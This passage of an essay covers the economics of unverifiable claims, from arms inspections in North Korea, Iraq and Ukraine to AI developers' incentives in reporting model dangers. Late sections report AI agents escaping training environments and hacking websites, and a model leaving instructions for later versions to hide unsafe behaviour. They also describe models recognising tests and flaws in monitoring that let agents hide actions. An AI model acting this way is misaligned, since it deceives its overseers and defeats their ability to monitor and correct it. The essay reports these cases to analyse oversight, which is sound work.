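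The visits settled whether the tunnels held a reactor, but they could not show what North Korea had once meant to put there or what it was doing elsewhere. In 2010, North Korea showed the American nuclear scientist Hecker a modern uranium enrichment plant at Yongbyon, although that is not evidence of what existed in 1998.

Paying for inspections also gives a state a reason to dig more suspicious-looking tunnels if it can sell access to empty ones. North Korea's reluctance to open the site turned out to be poor evidence that it was hiding a reactor there.

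### Why an unarmed state may refuse inspection

*Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström 2008) offers a general explanation of why a state with nothing to hide might keep inspectors out. In its model, a small power decides whether to seek advanced weapons and whether to admit inspectors, who never make mistakes. A big power then decides whether to attack. The big power may be a dove that never wants to attack an unarmed state, a hawk that attacks whether or not the small power is armed, or an opportunist that would attack only an unarmed state. The small power does not know which type it faces.

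Suppose the big power is a dove with probability 0.4, an opportunist with probability 0.5 and a hawk with probability 0.1. An attack costs the small power 100 if it is unarmed and 60 if it is armed. Its average losses, before the cost of any weapons, are:

| | Small power is unarmed | Small power is armed | Value of having weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors reveal the truth | 60 | 6 | 54 |
| Nobody admits inspectors, and opportunists hold back | 10 | 6 | 4 |

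An unarmed state refuses inspection because admitting inspectors would show opportunists that they can safely attack, which would raise its average loss from 10 to 60. An armed state also refuses, because it has nothing to gain from inspection when opportunists are already holding back.

The opportunists hold back only if they think the small power may well be armed. Suppose weapons cost 2 for 30% of small powers, perhaps because they already have the factories, and 20 for the rest. Without inspections, weapons are worth 4, so only the first group buys them. Suppose also that an opportunist gains 20 from attacking an unarmed state and loses 80 from attacking an armed one. It would then lose 10 on average by attacking a state that refuses inspection, so the 30% chance that the state is armed is enough to deter it.

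Refusal is uninformative in this equilibrium, so the big power should still believe that the small power is armed with probability 0.3. The model also has an equilibrium in which armed states show their weapons, much as claimants with strong evidence do when unravelling works. A state that refuses in that equilibrium must be unarmed, so refusal does not suggest guilt in either equilibrium.

Armed states may refuse inspections somewhat more often than unarmed ones. If 90% of armed states and 80% of unarmed states refused, a refusal would raise the probability of weapons from 30% to about 33%. A refusal is strong evidence of weapons only if most unarmed states would admit inspectors.

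In the full model, opportunists differ in how eager they are to attack, and some attack despite doubt about whether the state is armed. An armed state might then want to deter them by showing its weapons. But its leader might be "crazy", meaning more likely to share weapons with terrorists. If the big power would take an open display as a sign of such a leader, even an armed state prefers to keep its weapons hidden.

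Inspections can also make weapons more common. In the example, every small power would arm if inspectors were going to reveal the truth, because weapons would then be worth 54. Even an opportunist is better off not knowing, since 70% of the states it faces are unarmed without inspections. But if weapons cost everyone more than 54, the big power could insist on inspections and no small power would arm.

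Baliga and Sjöström also let the big power send a message first. In one equilibrium, some opportunists demand inspections, which leads the small power to arm and show its weapons. Hawks and doves both send a conciliatory message, because they want the small power to stay unarmed and don't need an inspection to decide what to do. This equilibrium fails if hawks are too common, because the small power then stops trusting conciliatory messages.

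### Iraq in 2002–03

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes. UN inspectors left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and Iraq kept them out for almost four years. In 2002 the American and British governments claimed that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. They asked other governments to help force Iraq to disarm, and later to support an invasion.

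States that pressed secret claims about Iraq's weapons won several concessions. The US Congress authorised war in October 2002. In November the Security Council voted unanimously to give Iraq a final chance to disarm, and inspectors returned that month. On 5 February 2003, US Secretary of State Colin Powell presented intelligence to the Council. He played recordings of Iraqi officers and showed satellite photographs, along with drawings of mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. He said that "solid sources" supported every statement he made.

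Powell's presentation resembled Stevenson's in 1962, but the evidence was weaker. Specialists could recognise missiles and launchers in the Cuban photographs. Powell's pictures showed buildings and vehicles, and his audience had to rely on his account of what was inside. The claim about mobile laboratories came mainly from one Iraqi informant, code-named Curveball, who had spoken to German intelligence and whose story proved to be invented.

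Meanwhile, inspectors carried out more than 700 inspections in Iraq to check the claims. They found some missiles that exceeded the permitted range, but no stocks of chemical or biological weapons. On 7 March the head of the IAEA, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Council that his inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme, and that documents about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were not authentic. The United States and Britain could not win the Council's support for war, but invaded on 20 March with a few allies.

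The Iraq Survey Group, which the American government set up to search for the weapons, reported in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had no significant stocks of chemical or biological weapons when the war began. It also concluded that Saddam Hussein, Iraq's leader, wanted to restore his weapons programmes once international sanctions ended. An American presidential commission found in 2005 that the intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their judgments about Iraqi weapons before the war. Analysts had tended to explain away contrary evidence as Iraqi deception, which made their view as hard to disprove as the claim of a missile gap. An inquiry led by John Chilcot concluded in 2016 that the British government had presented its judgments with a certainty the evidence did not justify.

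Baliga and Sjöström use Iraq to introduce their model. They cite research on Iraqi records which found that Saddam told his closest colleagues Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction, but refused to remove all doubt because he thought doing so would encourage an attack. This fits Iraq's behavior from 1998 to 2002, when it had little to hide but still kept inspectors out.

The model fits events much less well after November 2002. Iraq admitted the inspectors, but the United States invaded anyway. The American government may have been a hawk in the model's sense and would have attacked whatever the inspectors reported. Or it may not have trusted the inspectors to find hidden weapons, whereas inspectors in the model never make mistakes.

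Iraq may also have had trouble proving that it had disarmed, even when it tried. It had secretly destroyed many weapons in 1991 and could not fully document their destruction. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who studied Iraqi sources, disputes that ambiguity was a deliberate policy. She argues that the regime faced a dilemma because showing it had disarmed meant admitting how much it had lied about earlier, and that its officials did not always carry out orders to cooperate.

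It is also unclear whom Saddam was trying to deter. After his capture, he told an American interrogator that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weakness than about the American reaction to his keeping inspectors out. Baliga and Sjöström's model has only one potential attacker, and they leave cases with several to later work. If there were two, a state's silence could fool a neighbour into caution but also provoke a distant power.

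### Warnings before the invasion of Ukraine

From late 2021, the United States warned that Russia was preparing to invade Ukraine. In December, American officials told reporters that the plan could involve up to 175,000 troops. American and British officials then released more specific claims, including that Russia planned to fake a Ukrainian attack as an excuse for war. They faced the usual disclosure dilemma, in which publishing intelligence can expose its sources. They accepted some of that risk because they hoped to deter Russia, undermine its excuses and prepare their allies.

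Outsiders could check only part of the American claim that Russia was planning to invade Ukraine. Commercial satellite images showed Russian forces gathering near the border, but not whether President Putin had decided to use them. When a reporter asked in February 2022 for evidence of an alleged Russian plan to film a staged attack, a State Department spokesman treated the government's own announcement as the evidence. Faulty intelligence about Iraqi weapons had also damaged American credibility. Secretary of State Antony Blinken acknowledged to the Security Council on 17 February that some people remembered intelligence that had proved wrong, and said he would gladly accept criticism if Russia did not invade.

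Governments responded in different ways. Some sent Ukraine more weapons, and the United States and its allies prepared sanctions. But Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, complained in January that talk of imminent war was causing panic and harming the economy. The head of France's armed forces later said that French intelligence had thought an invasion unlikely because Russia would lose too much by it.

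Russia invaded on 24 February, so the main warning was correct, but it did not deter Putin. Some of the other claims are harder to judge. The staged film never appeared, perhaps because the warning spoiled the plan or because there had been no such plan. Many American officials wrongly expected Kyiv to fall within days.

The allies could prepare sanctions without fully believing the warning, because they would impose the heaviest ones only if Russia attacked. Such conditional concessions do little harm if the claim is false. Ukraine could not wait for an attack before acting, because troops and supplies in the wrong place on the first day would be hard to move later. The invasion of Iraq could not be made conditional on later proof either, since only an occupying force could search the whole country.

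### What five famous cases can show

These cases show that governments have won large concessions with both true and false claims, but not how often secret claims are true. Suppose states make 100 such claims, of which 20 are false, and historians write about half of the false ones but only a tenth of the true ones. The history books will then describe ten false claims and eight true ones, and readers may conclude that most secret claims are false.

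Claims that officials quietly ignored are especially hard to find, because nobody had much reason to record them if nothing happened afterwards. Historians know about Keating's warning because photographs confirmed it within days. A similar warning that was never confirmed would look like ordinary political talk, whether or not it was true.

The records are incomplete even for famous cases. The CIA's document collection *Cuban Missile Crisis 1962* warns that officials wrote many of the documents hastily and that some contain errors. It also notes that many questions were still unanswered thirty years later because of secrecy.

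Five cases also cannot separate the effect of evidence from the other differences between them. Kennedy had photographs in 1962, but he also had a strong navy close to Cuba and something to offer in return. Powell's evidence was weaker, and he was asking for an invasion rather than a blockade. A fairer test would start with a complete list of the claims that reached a government, including those it rejected, and compare similar requests backed by different kinds of evidence.

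## Do AI developers gain by overstating or understating what their tests find?

AI developers make claims about products that they build and hope to sell, whereas the states in these cases mostly made claims about each other's weapons. If a test shows that a model is dangerous, a regulator may delay its release, but an investor may conclude that the model is powerful. A developer can therefore have reasons both to understate and to overstate a result.

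### What the developer knows

A regulator often first hears of a model when the developer announces it. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), many partners had already been using Claude Mythos Preview for several weeks when the company announced it on 7 April.

The developer also knows which tests it ran but didn't report, and how hard it tried to draw out what the model could do. This work, called elicitation, can change a result a great deal. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, let Mythos Preview process up to 100 million tokens (words or parts of words) in each simulated cyberattack. The model was still making progress as it approached that limit, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. A developer that stopped at 10 million tokens could have truthfully reported weaker results.

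Incidents are another kind of private information. In September 2026, the outside evaluation lab Transluce revealed that OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had hacked American and Australian government websites, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*. Regulators cannot count incidents that developers don't report and outsiders don't find.

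### Why a developer might hide bad news

Reporting a danger can delay a release, and it creates a record that lawyers can later use to show that the developer knew. Suppose a developer would lose 40 from the delay if it reported a severe danger. If it stays silent, it has a 20% chance of an accident that exposes what it knew and costs it 100 in damages. Its average loss from silence is then 20, half the loss from reporting. The developer would report the danger only if the chance of exposure were above 40%, or the damages were above 200, with the other number unchanged.

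A regulator could pay developers to report bad news, but they would then have less reason to prevent it. In *Is no news bad news?*, Levitt and Snyder (1997) studied an employer whose worker learns early whether a project is likely to succeed. They found that the employer can get this information without paying for it only if she will not use it to intervene in a way that affects the outcome. Suppose the worker earns a bonus if the project succeeds, and the employer cancels any project he reports to be in trouble. He will then report trouble only if she makes up for the lost bonus, but that payment gives him less reason to keep the project out of trouble.

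A regulator wants early warnings so that it can intervene. Levitt and Snyder's reasoning implies that it should not expect developers to volunteer them without a reward, but that a generous reward for reporting dangerous models would weaken the incentive to build safe ones.

### Why a developer might exaggerate

A developer can also gain if people think its product is dangerous. Investors may take the danger as a sign that the product is powerful, and governments may want contracts with whoever makes it. Alarm may lead to rules that are easier for large companies to follow. A rule requiring every developer to spend $10 million on tests would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company earning $10 billion, but 20% of the revenue of one earning $50 million. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, told the Associated Press that the leading developers were using safety to build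 a "moat" around their business, according to the Los Angeles Times.

Developers can also gain influence over the rules. Conrad Stosz, who once led the American government's AI testing centre, noted that the companies were promising to set their own terms for audits and choose their own evaluators, not asking for more oversight from the centre. Stosz now works at Transluce, which does such evaluations, so he has a stake in who carries them out.

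These opposing motives resemble what economists call countervailing incentives, where the truth determines whether the party that knows it wants to overstate or understate it. *Countervailing incentives in agency problems* (Lewis and Sappington, 1989) studies a regulated company whose fixed costs are lower when its cost of making each unit is higher. If the company claims a high unit cost, the regulator pays it more per unit but less for fixed costs, because the claim implies that those are low. *Countervailing Incentives in Adverse Selection Models* (Aguirre and Beitia, 2014) explains that companies with low unit costs are then tempted to overstate them, while companies with high unit costs are tempted to understate them. The regulator's best policy is to offer the same terms to a range of companies with intermediate unit costs.

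A developer might similarly exaggerate a mild danger and play down a severe one. Suppose severity runs from 0 to 100, and each point the regulator believes adds 2 to the developer's payoff through public help and prestige, while the resulting restrictions subtract the square of the believed severity, divided by 40. The developer does best if the regulator believes the severity is 40, which gives it a payoff of 80 − 40 = 40. An honest report of 10 would give it 17.5, and an honest report of 80 would give it 0. If nobody can check, developers at both ends of the scale will claim 40, and the regulator will learn nothing from the claim. A regulator that knows only that developers have "an incentive to lie" therefore cannot tell whether to adjust their claims up or down.

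### One announcement, two audiences

Developers usually speak to regulators and investors at the same time, and this can make them more honest. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) studies a speaker whose unverifiable claim affects the decisions of two listeners. In one example, a firm wants its lenders to think it is profitable and its union to think it is not. Neither would believe the firm in private, but if it has to tell both the same thing, its incentive to overstate its profits may offset its incentive to understate them.

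Suppose an AI model is either ordinary or both powerful and dangerous. If regulators believe it is dangerous, they delay it. The delay costs the developer 40 if the model is ordinary but only 20 if it is dangerous, because accidents would have reduced a dangerous model's profits anyway. If investors believe the model is powerful, they provide extra funding worth 30 to the developer.

| Effect of a public claim that the model is dangerous | Model is dangerous | Model is ordinary |
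|---|---|---|
| Extra money from investors | 30 | 30 |
| Cost of the delay | 20 | 40 |
| Net gain | 10 | −10 |

In private, the developer would always tell regulators that the model was ordinary and investors that it was powerful, so neither would learn anything. In public, where both hear the same claim, the developer gains from saying the model is dangerous only if that is true. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline. The delay discourages false claims, as the cost of withholding a product does in the earlier example of a costly signal.

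Mutual discipline requires the two motives to be similar in strength. Whatever it had found, the developer would claim danger if the extra money from investors were worth more than 40, and deny danger if it were worth less than 20. If regulators never delayed anything, every developer would claim danger, because doing so would carry no penalty. Investors and regulators therefore learn more from a public warning when the government is likely to act on it.

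A second audience can also stop a speaker from being honest with the first, which Farrell and Gibbons call subversion. A developer might tell a regulator about a security flaw in private, because the regulator can help fix it, but deny the flaw in public for fear of scaring investors. Farrell and Gibbons proved that a speaker who would be honest with each audience in private would also be honest with both in public, though someone honest in public may not be honest with each of them in private.

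In *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, Battaglini and Makarov tested games of this kind in a laboratory. They found that speakers conveyed more information when the theory allowed an honest equilibrium than when it allowed only uninformative messages, and that adding a second audience changed communication between the speaker and the first. The subjects knew the payoffs, but a regulator has to guess what a warning is worth to a developer.

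### Danger is easier to prove than safety

A developer can prove that a model can break into a network by having it do so in front of witnesses. A failed attempt does not prove that the model lacks the ability, because the testers may have given it poor instructions, too little time or the wrong tools.

In April 2026, Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack that AISI uses to test whether models can attack industrial equipment. AISI cautioned that this did not necessarily show the model was bad at such attacks, because it had got stuck in the part of the simulation that involved ordinary office computers. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that a newer version, which AISI tested in May, completed the attack in three of ten attempts. The earlier version may have lacked the ability, but a regulator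 reassured by the April result would still have been wrong about the model within about a month.

A test can also miss a capability by chance. A model that succeeds in one attempt out of 20 on average will fail ten attempts in a row about 60% of the time, but an attacker who can make 100 attempts with it is almost certain to succeed at least once.

Understatement is harder to expose than overstatement. If a developer says that its model can do something alarming, the responder can ask for a demonstration, and should be suspicious of a refusal unless there is a good reason for secrecy. If a developer says that its model cannot do something, it can offer many genuine failures as evidence, and outsiders will struggle to tell whether the model lacked the ability or the tests were too weak to reveal it.

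Demonstrations have limits too. AISI's simulations showed that Mythos Preview could do something dangerous, but not how much harm it would do in practice. The simulated networks had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-protected target.

### GPT-2

The best-known early case of a developer withholding a model because of its dangers is GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019. The model could write unusually fluent text, but OpenAI released only a much smaller version, saying that people might use the full model to produce fake news, spam or abuse. It asked other researchers to discuss how to publish such work, and suggested that governments consider monitoring the technology's spread and effects. Critics accused OpenAI of seeking publicity, and some researchers complained that they couldn't check its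 results.

OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in stages, ending with the full model in November 2019, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then, two researchers had built and published a model of similar size.

GPT-2 did little visible harm, but OpenAI had warned only that misuse was possible. The staged release may have given people time to prepare, though it probably could not have contained the technology for long, since someone outside OpenAI copied the model independently. OpenAI asked for so little that a false alarm would mainly have delayed others' research, so the case is a weak precedent for judging warnings that come with demands for laws or public money.

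### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic was far more specific in April 2026, when it said that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old. Automated tests had run the line of video software code containing another flaw five million times without detecting it.

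Anthropic withheld the model from the public and gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations, so that they could repair their software first. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) later explained in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic had worried most about the model's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks.

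In announcing the limited release, Anthropic asked other companies to join the effort and offered to help governments assess the risks, but it did not ask for new laws. It also argued that the United States and its allies had to keep a "decisive lead" in AI, which would suit an American AI developer. Anthropic promised $4 million in donations and up to $100 million in free use of the model, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

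Anthropic therefore lost revenue from ordinary customers through the limited release, but gained publicity and introduced its model to some of the world's richest companies. As with the withheld product in the earlier example, outsiders cannot tell from the lost sales alone whether sending the signal left the company worse off on balance. In October 2026 Anthropic widened access for security professionals, including to a later Mythos model.

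#### The doubters' tests

Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices. Someone who had used Mythos to examine curl's code sent him a report listing five "confirmed" security flaws (Stenberg 2026, *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*). His team accepted one, of low severity, and judged that three were false alarms and one was an ordinary bug. Other AI tools had already led to between 200 and 300 repairs in the previous eight to ten months. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was "primarily marketing".

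This was a fair test by someone who had reason to want curl's flaws found, but he acknowledged that it covered only one project. Curl is also among the most thoroughly checked programs, so even a much better tool might have found little. In a later post, collected in *All posts by Daniel Stenberg* (2026), he announced that the next version of curl would fix 22 security flaws, one of high severity. He did not say who or what had found them. The Mythos scan seems to have missed some of them, unless programmers introduced them all after the scan.

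Stanislav Fort, founder of the security company AISLE, gave small, cheap models the code containing flaws that Anthropic had publicised. His *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* reports that all eight models he tested found a serious flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. Vidoc Security also tried to repeat Anthropic's results, using older models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*.

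Fort had already picked out the relevant code for the models, so their task was much easier than searching an entire operating system. According to the essay *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, the models also received hints about what to look for. When Fort later gave models the repaired code, most of them still reported a flaw. Only one of the six models in that comparison was right every time about both the flawed and repaired versions. None of the models he asked thought of Mythos Preview's method of fitting its attack into the available space, though some suggested other methods that he did not test. Fort acknowledged that his experiments did not show that cheap models could find and exploit such a flaw by themselves. In a discussion of the essay, he replied that AISLE's real discoveries were better evidence of what its system could do. His company sells a competing service,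 so he also gains if customers think they don't need Mythos.

#### What outsiders confirmed

AISI found that Mythos Preview completed 73% of its expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. It was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. AISI later judged that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had progressed well beyond its recent estimate that cyber capabilities were doubling every 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

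In June, the research organisation Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which separates the ability to find flaws from the ability to exploit them. The review combined about 15 sets of tests, mostly of exploitation, and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. Some people had thought the model was no better than GPT-5.5 because they had seen results for an earlier version.

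The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. At 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws reported in May was 262% above the 2025 average. But Anthropic was also paying for a lot of searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. Epoch AI thought the main improvements here were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws mattered.

Outsiders have thus confirmed much of Anthropic's claim, but how far Mythos Preview was ahead of other models remains in doubt. If cheap models can find the same flaws, as the sceptics' findings suggest, Anthropic has less of a lead to advertise, but the public faces a greater danger, because withholding one model would not keep the ability from criminals. Stenberg himself warned that anyone with time and willing to experiment could now find security problems.

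### The warnings of September 2026

Later warnings were broader and much harder to test. In June 2026, as Daily Sabah reported, Anthropic and OpenAI were both discussing recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their successors with little human help. Anthropic called it plausible but uncertain and warned that people might lose control. OpenAI predicted it would arrive by March 2028 and treated it as a goal. Developers can therefore use the same forecast to warn governments and make promises to investors.

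Both companies had announced early that month that they had filed preliminary applications to sell shares to the public. Anthropic also proposed a temporary worldwide halt to AI development, provided no competitor took advantage of it. OpenAI proposed an international body that could slow development if necessary.

In September, an Anthropic engineer named Jacob Coxon resigned and publicly called for a pause. The heads of both companies then said the most advanced models were dangerous and needed regulation and independent testing before release. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that the evaluation organisation METR could help examine his company's safety practices. OpenAI representatives said they had talked with other developers, including Anthropic and Google, about pausing development.

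President Trump rejected the call for regulation and dismissed talk of risks to humanity as a "hoax" meant to help China. Some Democratic governors were keen to show they took the warnings seriously, but the companies did not get the federal action they had asked for, apart from a voluntary White House accord. It is too early to say what the companies gained from investors.

The two-audience example shows why the timing is suspicious. With share sales approaching, investors' opinions mattered a great deal to both companies. Trump had shown little interest in regulating AI, so they had little reason to expect that a warning would lead to a compulsory delay. A company that had found nothing alarming might have said much the same. Anthropic's conditional offer to halt is similarly uninformative, because few people expected the condition to be met soon and the company gave up little by making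 the offer. But a sincere developer might also make its offer conditional, because pausing alone could let a less careful rival take the lead.

### Is it fearmongering?

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was the Trump administration's top AI adviser, has accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering". He says that it wants regulation in order to sideline its competitors, and Daily Sabah reports that the AI researcher Yann LeCun has made similar arguments. Gary Marcus, an academic known for criticising AI hype, said that the two companies' talk of slowing down seemed to him like "pre-IPO marketing" aimed at a public backlash against AI. Taken as a reason to ignore the warnings, the charge has four premises:

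1. The companies gain money or influence when people believe the warnings.
2. They would give the same warnings if the danger were small.
3. The danger is in fact small.
4. If the first three are true, governments should not act on the warnings.

The arguments from Sacks and LeCun depend on the first premise holding for regulation, which means new rules would have to hurt rivals more than they hurt Anthropic. Marcus's argument depends on it holding for investors and the public. He also criticizes the companies' promises to slow down, which could be empty even if the danger were real.

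Good evidence supports the first premise, though nobody has measured the gains or weighed them against the harm that frightening announcements may do to a company's reputation. The second premise is plausible but hard to prove, because it depends on what the companies would have said in other circumstances.

Even if the first two claims are true, the third does not follow. In the running example, a warning that every claimant would give leaves the responder's belief at its initial 0.2 rather than lowering it to zero. A company's motive to warn is a good reason to ignore its word and look for other evidence, but it doesn't help predict what that evidence will show.

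#### The companies' replies

An Anthropic spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had called for regulation for several years. OpenAI has proposed an international authority that could limit the growth of AI capabilities since 2023. This is evidence against the idea that either company invented its concern for the share sale. It is much weaker evidence against Sacks's version of the charge, because a company could have wanted to burden its rivals all along.

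Their conduct also gives critics some support. Both companies were releasing new models every four to six weeks. In February, Anthropic separated the safety commitments it would keep on its own from those it thought the whole industry should adopt but would not adopt alone. A company that believed its own warnings might still behave this way if it thought its rivals would carry on regardless.

#### Incidents that embarrassed the companies

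In the months before the September warnings, agents from leading developers escaped their closed training environments and hacked outside websites. These incidents are better evidence than the companies' statements because they made the companies look careless. A company inventing a danger for marketing would more likely choose one that made it look powerful and responsible. An outside lab revealed some of the hacking, which also makes it unlikely that the developers staged it.

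The incidents show that current systems can cause harm without authorisation and that their developers do not always prevent it. They are weaker evidence for claims about systems escaping human control altogether.

#### Pauses in training

When asked about the companies' motives, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed out that the company had recently paused training of its most advanced models. A pause can be a costly signal of danger if a developer whose training poses little danger would lose more by pausing. That may be true here, since a developer that believes its training is dangerous also gains from a pause by avoiding accidents.

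Outsiders do not know either cost. A short pause may also reassure investors or limit a company's liability after an incident. Suppose 80% of developers facing a severe danger would pause, as would 40% of those facing a mild one. A pause would then raise the responder's belief that the danger is severe from 0.2 to about 0.33, just enough to justify a concession in the running example. If the publicity led 60% of developers facing a mild danger to pause, that belief would rise only to 0.25. A regulator would learn more if it could confirm how long the pause lasted, what it covered and what the developer changed before starting again.

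#### Confirmation by outsiders

The case against the third premise is strongest for cyberattacks, where AISI got its results from its own tests. Nobody has comparable tests of whether AI systems will escape control or threaten humanity. Some people who quit the companies also fear these outcomes, including Coxon and Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024. They have less to gain from a share sale, although Kokotajlo now leads an organisation that campaigns on AI safety. Their agreement shows that insiders can hold these fears sincerely, but not that the fears are correct.

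The charge of fearmongering is therefore some reason to doubt the companies' requests, because a government has good reason to suspect that rules proposed by a large developer will suit large developers. But the charge does not justify dismissing the danger of cyberattacks, and it has not been shown to justify dismissing the other dangers. Kokotajlo's complaint about the companies was nearly the opposite of Sacks's. He said their talk was a way to "dissipate and redirect" public pressure that might otherwise have forced them to act.

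### Who gains from playing the danger down?

Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, told Trump during a phone call that he took on stage that there had been too much alarm about AI and that companies could choose their own pace. Nvidia sells the chips that developers use to train their models, so it would probably lose sales if they slowed down. It was also a launch partner in Anthropic's effort to repair software before others could attack it. Nvidia can take one danger seriously and still think other warnings are excessive, but its part in that effort is a better guide to its view of cyberattacks than Huang's general remark about alarm.

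Politicians have similar motives. AI has driven much of America's recent economic growth, and Trump has made deals that tie the economy more closely to the success of technology companies. Reassurance from such people should be judged the same way as warnings from developers. If Huang would say that the danger was exaggerated whatever the facts, his saying so should not make a responder think the danger is either smaller or greater.

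Although people who warn of a danger can be asked to demonstrate it, people who play it down have an advantage because they can say that no catastrophe has happened yet, and nobody can reasonably ask them to prove that none will.

A developer can also exaggerate one danger while playing down another. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, argued that talk of threats to human existence draws attention away from existing harms, such as the military use of AI. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging app Signal, made a similar point about surveillance and job losses. If they are right, a regulator would need to ask for each risk separately whether developers overstate or understate it, and look most carefully at the risks the company has the least to gain from discussing.

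### What published test reports leave out

Developers publish reports on the safety tests of many new models. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) examined what three of these reports disclosed about tests related to chemical and biological weapons. They chose reports from spring 2025 on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed available, and compared them with STREAM, a checklist all three researchers had helped to write.

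Of the 23 relevant items on the checklist, 16 were met fully or in part by at least one report, and seven were met by none. Those seven include giving a full account of elicitation, showing an example question, and stating clearly what evidence would prove the report's conclusions wrong. Without a full account of elicitation, readers cannot tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or a weak effort to draw out its abilities. A developer that hasn't stated what would prove its conclusions wrong can describe almost any score as reassuring or alarming.

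Choices about test design can also hide real changes. OpenAI reported results for o3 and its earlier model o1 on a test of solving virology lab problems, using a version in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, which created the test, later recommended a harder version in which the model must identify every correct answer.

| Version of the test | o1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Pick one correct answer, as OpenAI reported | 59% | 59% |
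| Identify every correct answer, as SecureBio later tested | 35% | 44% |

The easier version showed no progress, probably because both models had reached the highest score it could usefully measure. A reader who saw only the first row would therefore have underestimated the new model. This is not evidence that OpenAI meant to mislead anyone, because SecureBio published its recommendation after OpenAI's report.

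Google's report omitted human experts' scores. When Reed and colleagues added figures from other sources, Gemini 2.5 Pro appeared to do better than experts on three of the six tests and about as well on the other three. One of the comparisons was uneven because the experts had taken a harder version of the test.

The researchers had to judge for themselves how much detail was enough, although two of them scored most tests independently and they invited the companies to object. All three reports came out before STREAM existed, and developers may have improved their reporting since. Developers also have good reason to leave some details out, because test questions about weapons can themselves be dangerous, but they could still publish one example with the harmful parts removed. Anthropic's report described a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons without showing any of them, so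 outsiders could not tell whether the model had to recall a fact or plan a difficult procedure.

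## Can outside evaluators check developers' claims for a regulator?

A regulator reading a developer's test report sees only what the developer chose to include. It can learn more from outside evaluators who examine the developer's systems. Whether they can confirm or refute a claim depends on what the claim is about and how much the developer lets them see.

### What an evaluator has to see

The claim that a model cannot carry out a cyberattack is about the model, so an evaluator can test it by setting the model that task. The claim that a company would notice its own AI agents misbehaving is about the company's monitoring, and questioning the model will not settle it. Different claims call for different evidence:

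| Developer's claim | What an evaluator needs |
|---|---|
| The model cannot carry out a certain attack | The model, including a version without safeguards, and plenty of computing time |
| Training did not teach the model to deceive | Training data, the rewards the model received, and copies saved during training |
| The company would catch a misbehaving agent | The monitoring system, its past alerts, and permission to try to evade it |
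| AI is not dangerously speeding up the company's research | Results for unreleased models, records of computing use, and interviews with staff |

Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) explain in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that most outside evaluators have had access only to the model, typically through an interface that lets them send a question and read the answer. The paper recommends embedded evaluators, who work inside the company and have much the same access to its systems, documents and staff as an employee. Inspectors of nuclear plants, banks and meat producers already work on site.

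### Why testing the finished model can miss the point

A model may behave well during a test because it has recognised the test. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive people, found evidence of this in earlier work with OpenAI. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, while still in training, began leaving instructions for its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. An evaluator with the training records can search for such instructions, but one who can only question the finished model depends on its answers to reveal the behaviour.

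The problem may also lie outside the model. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents, and found several flaws the company had not known about. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to OpenAI. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported that they found a weakness agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. These flaws were all in the companies' monitoring systems, so even a perfect test of the models would have missed them.

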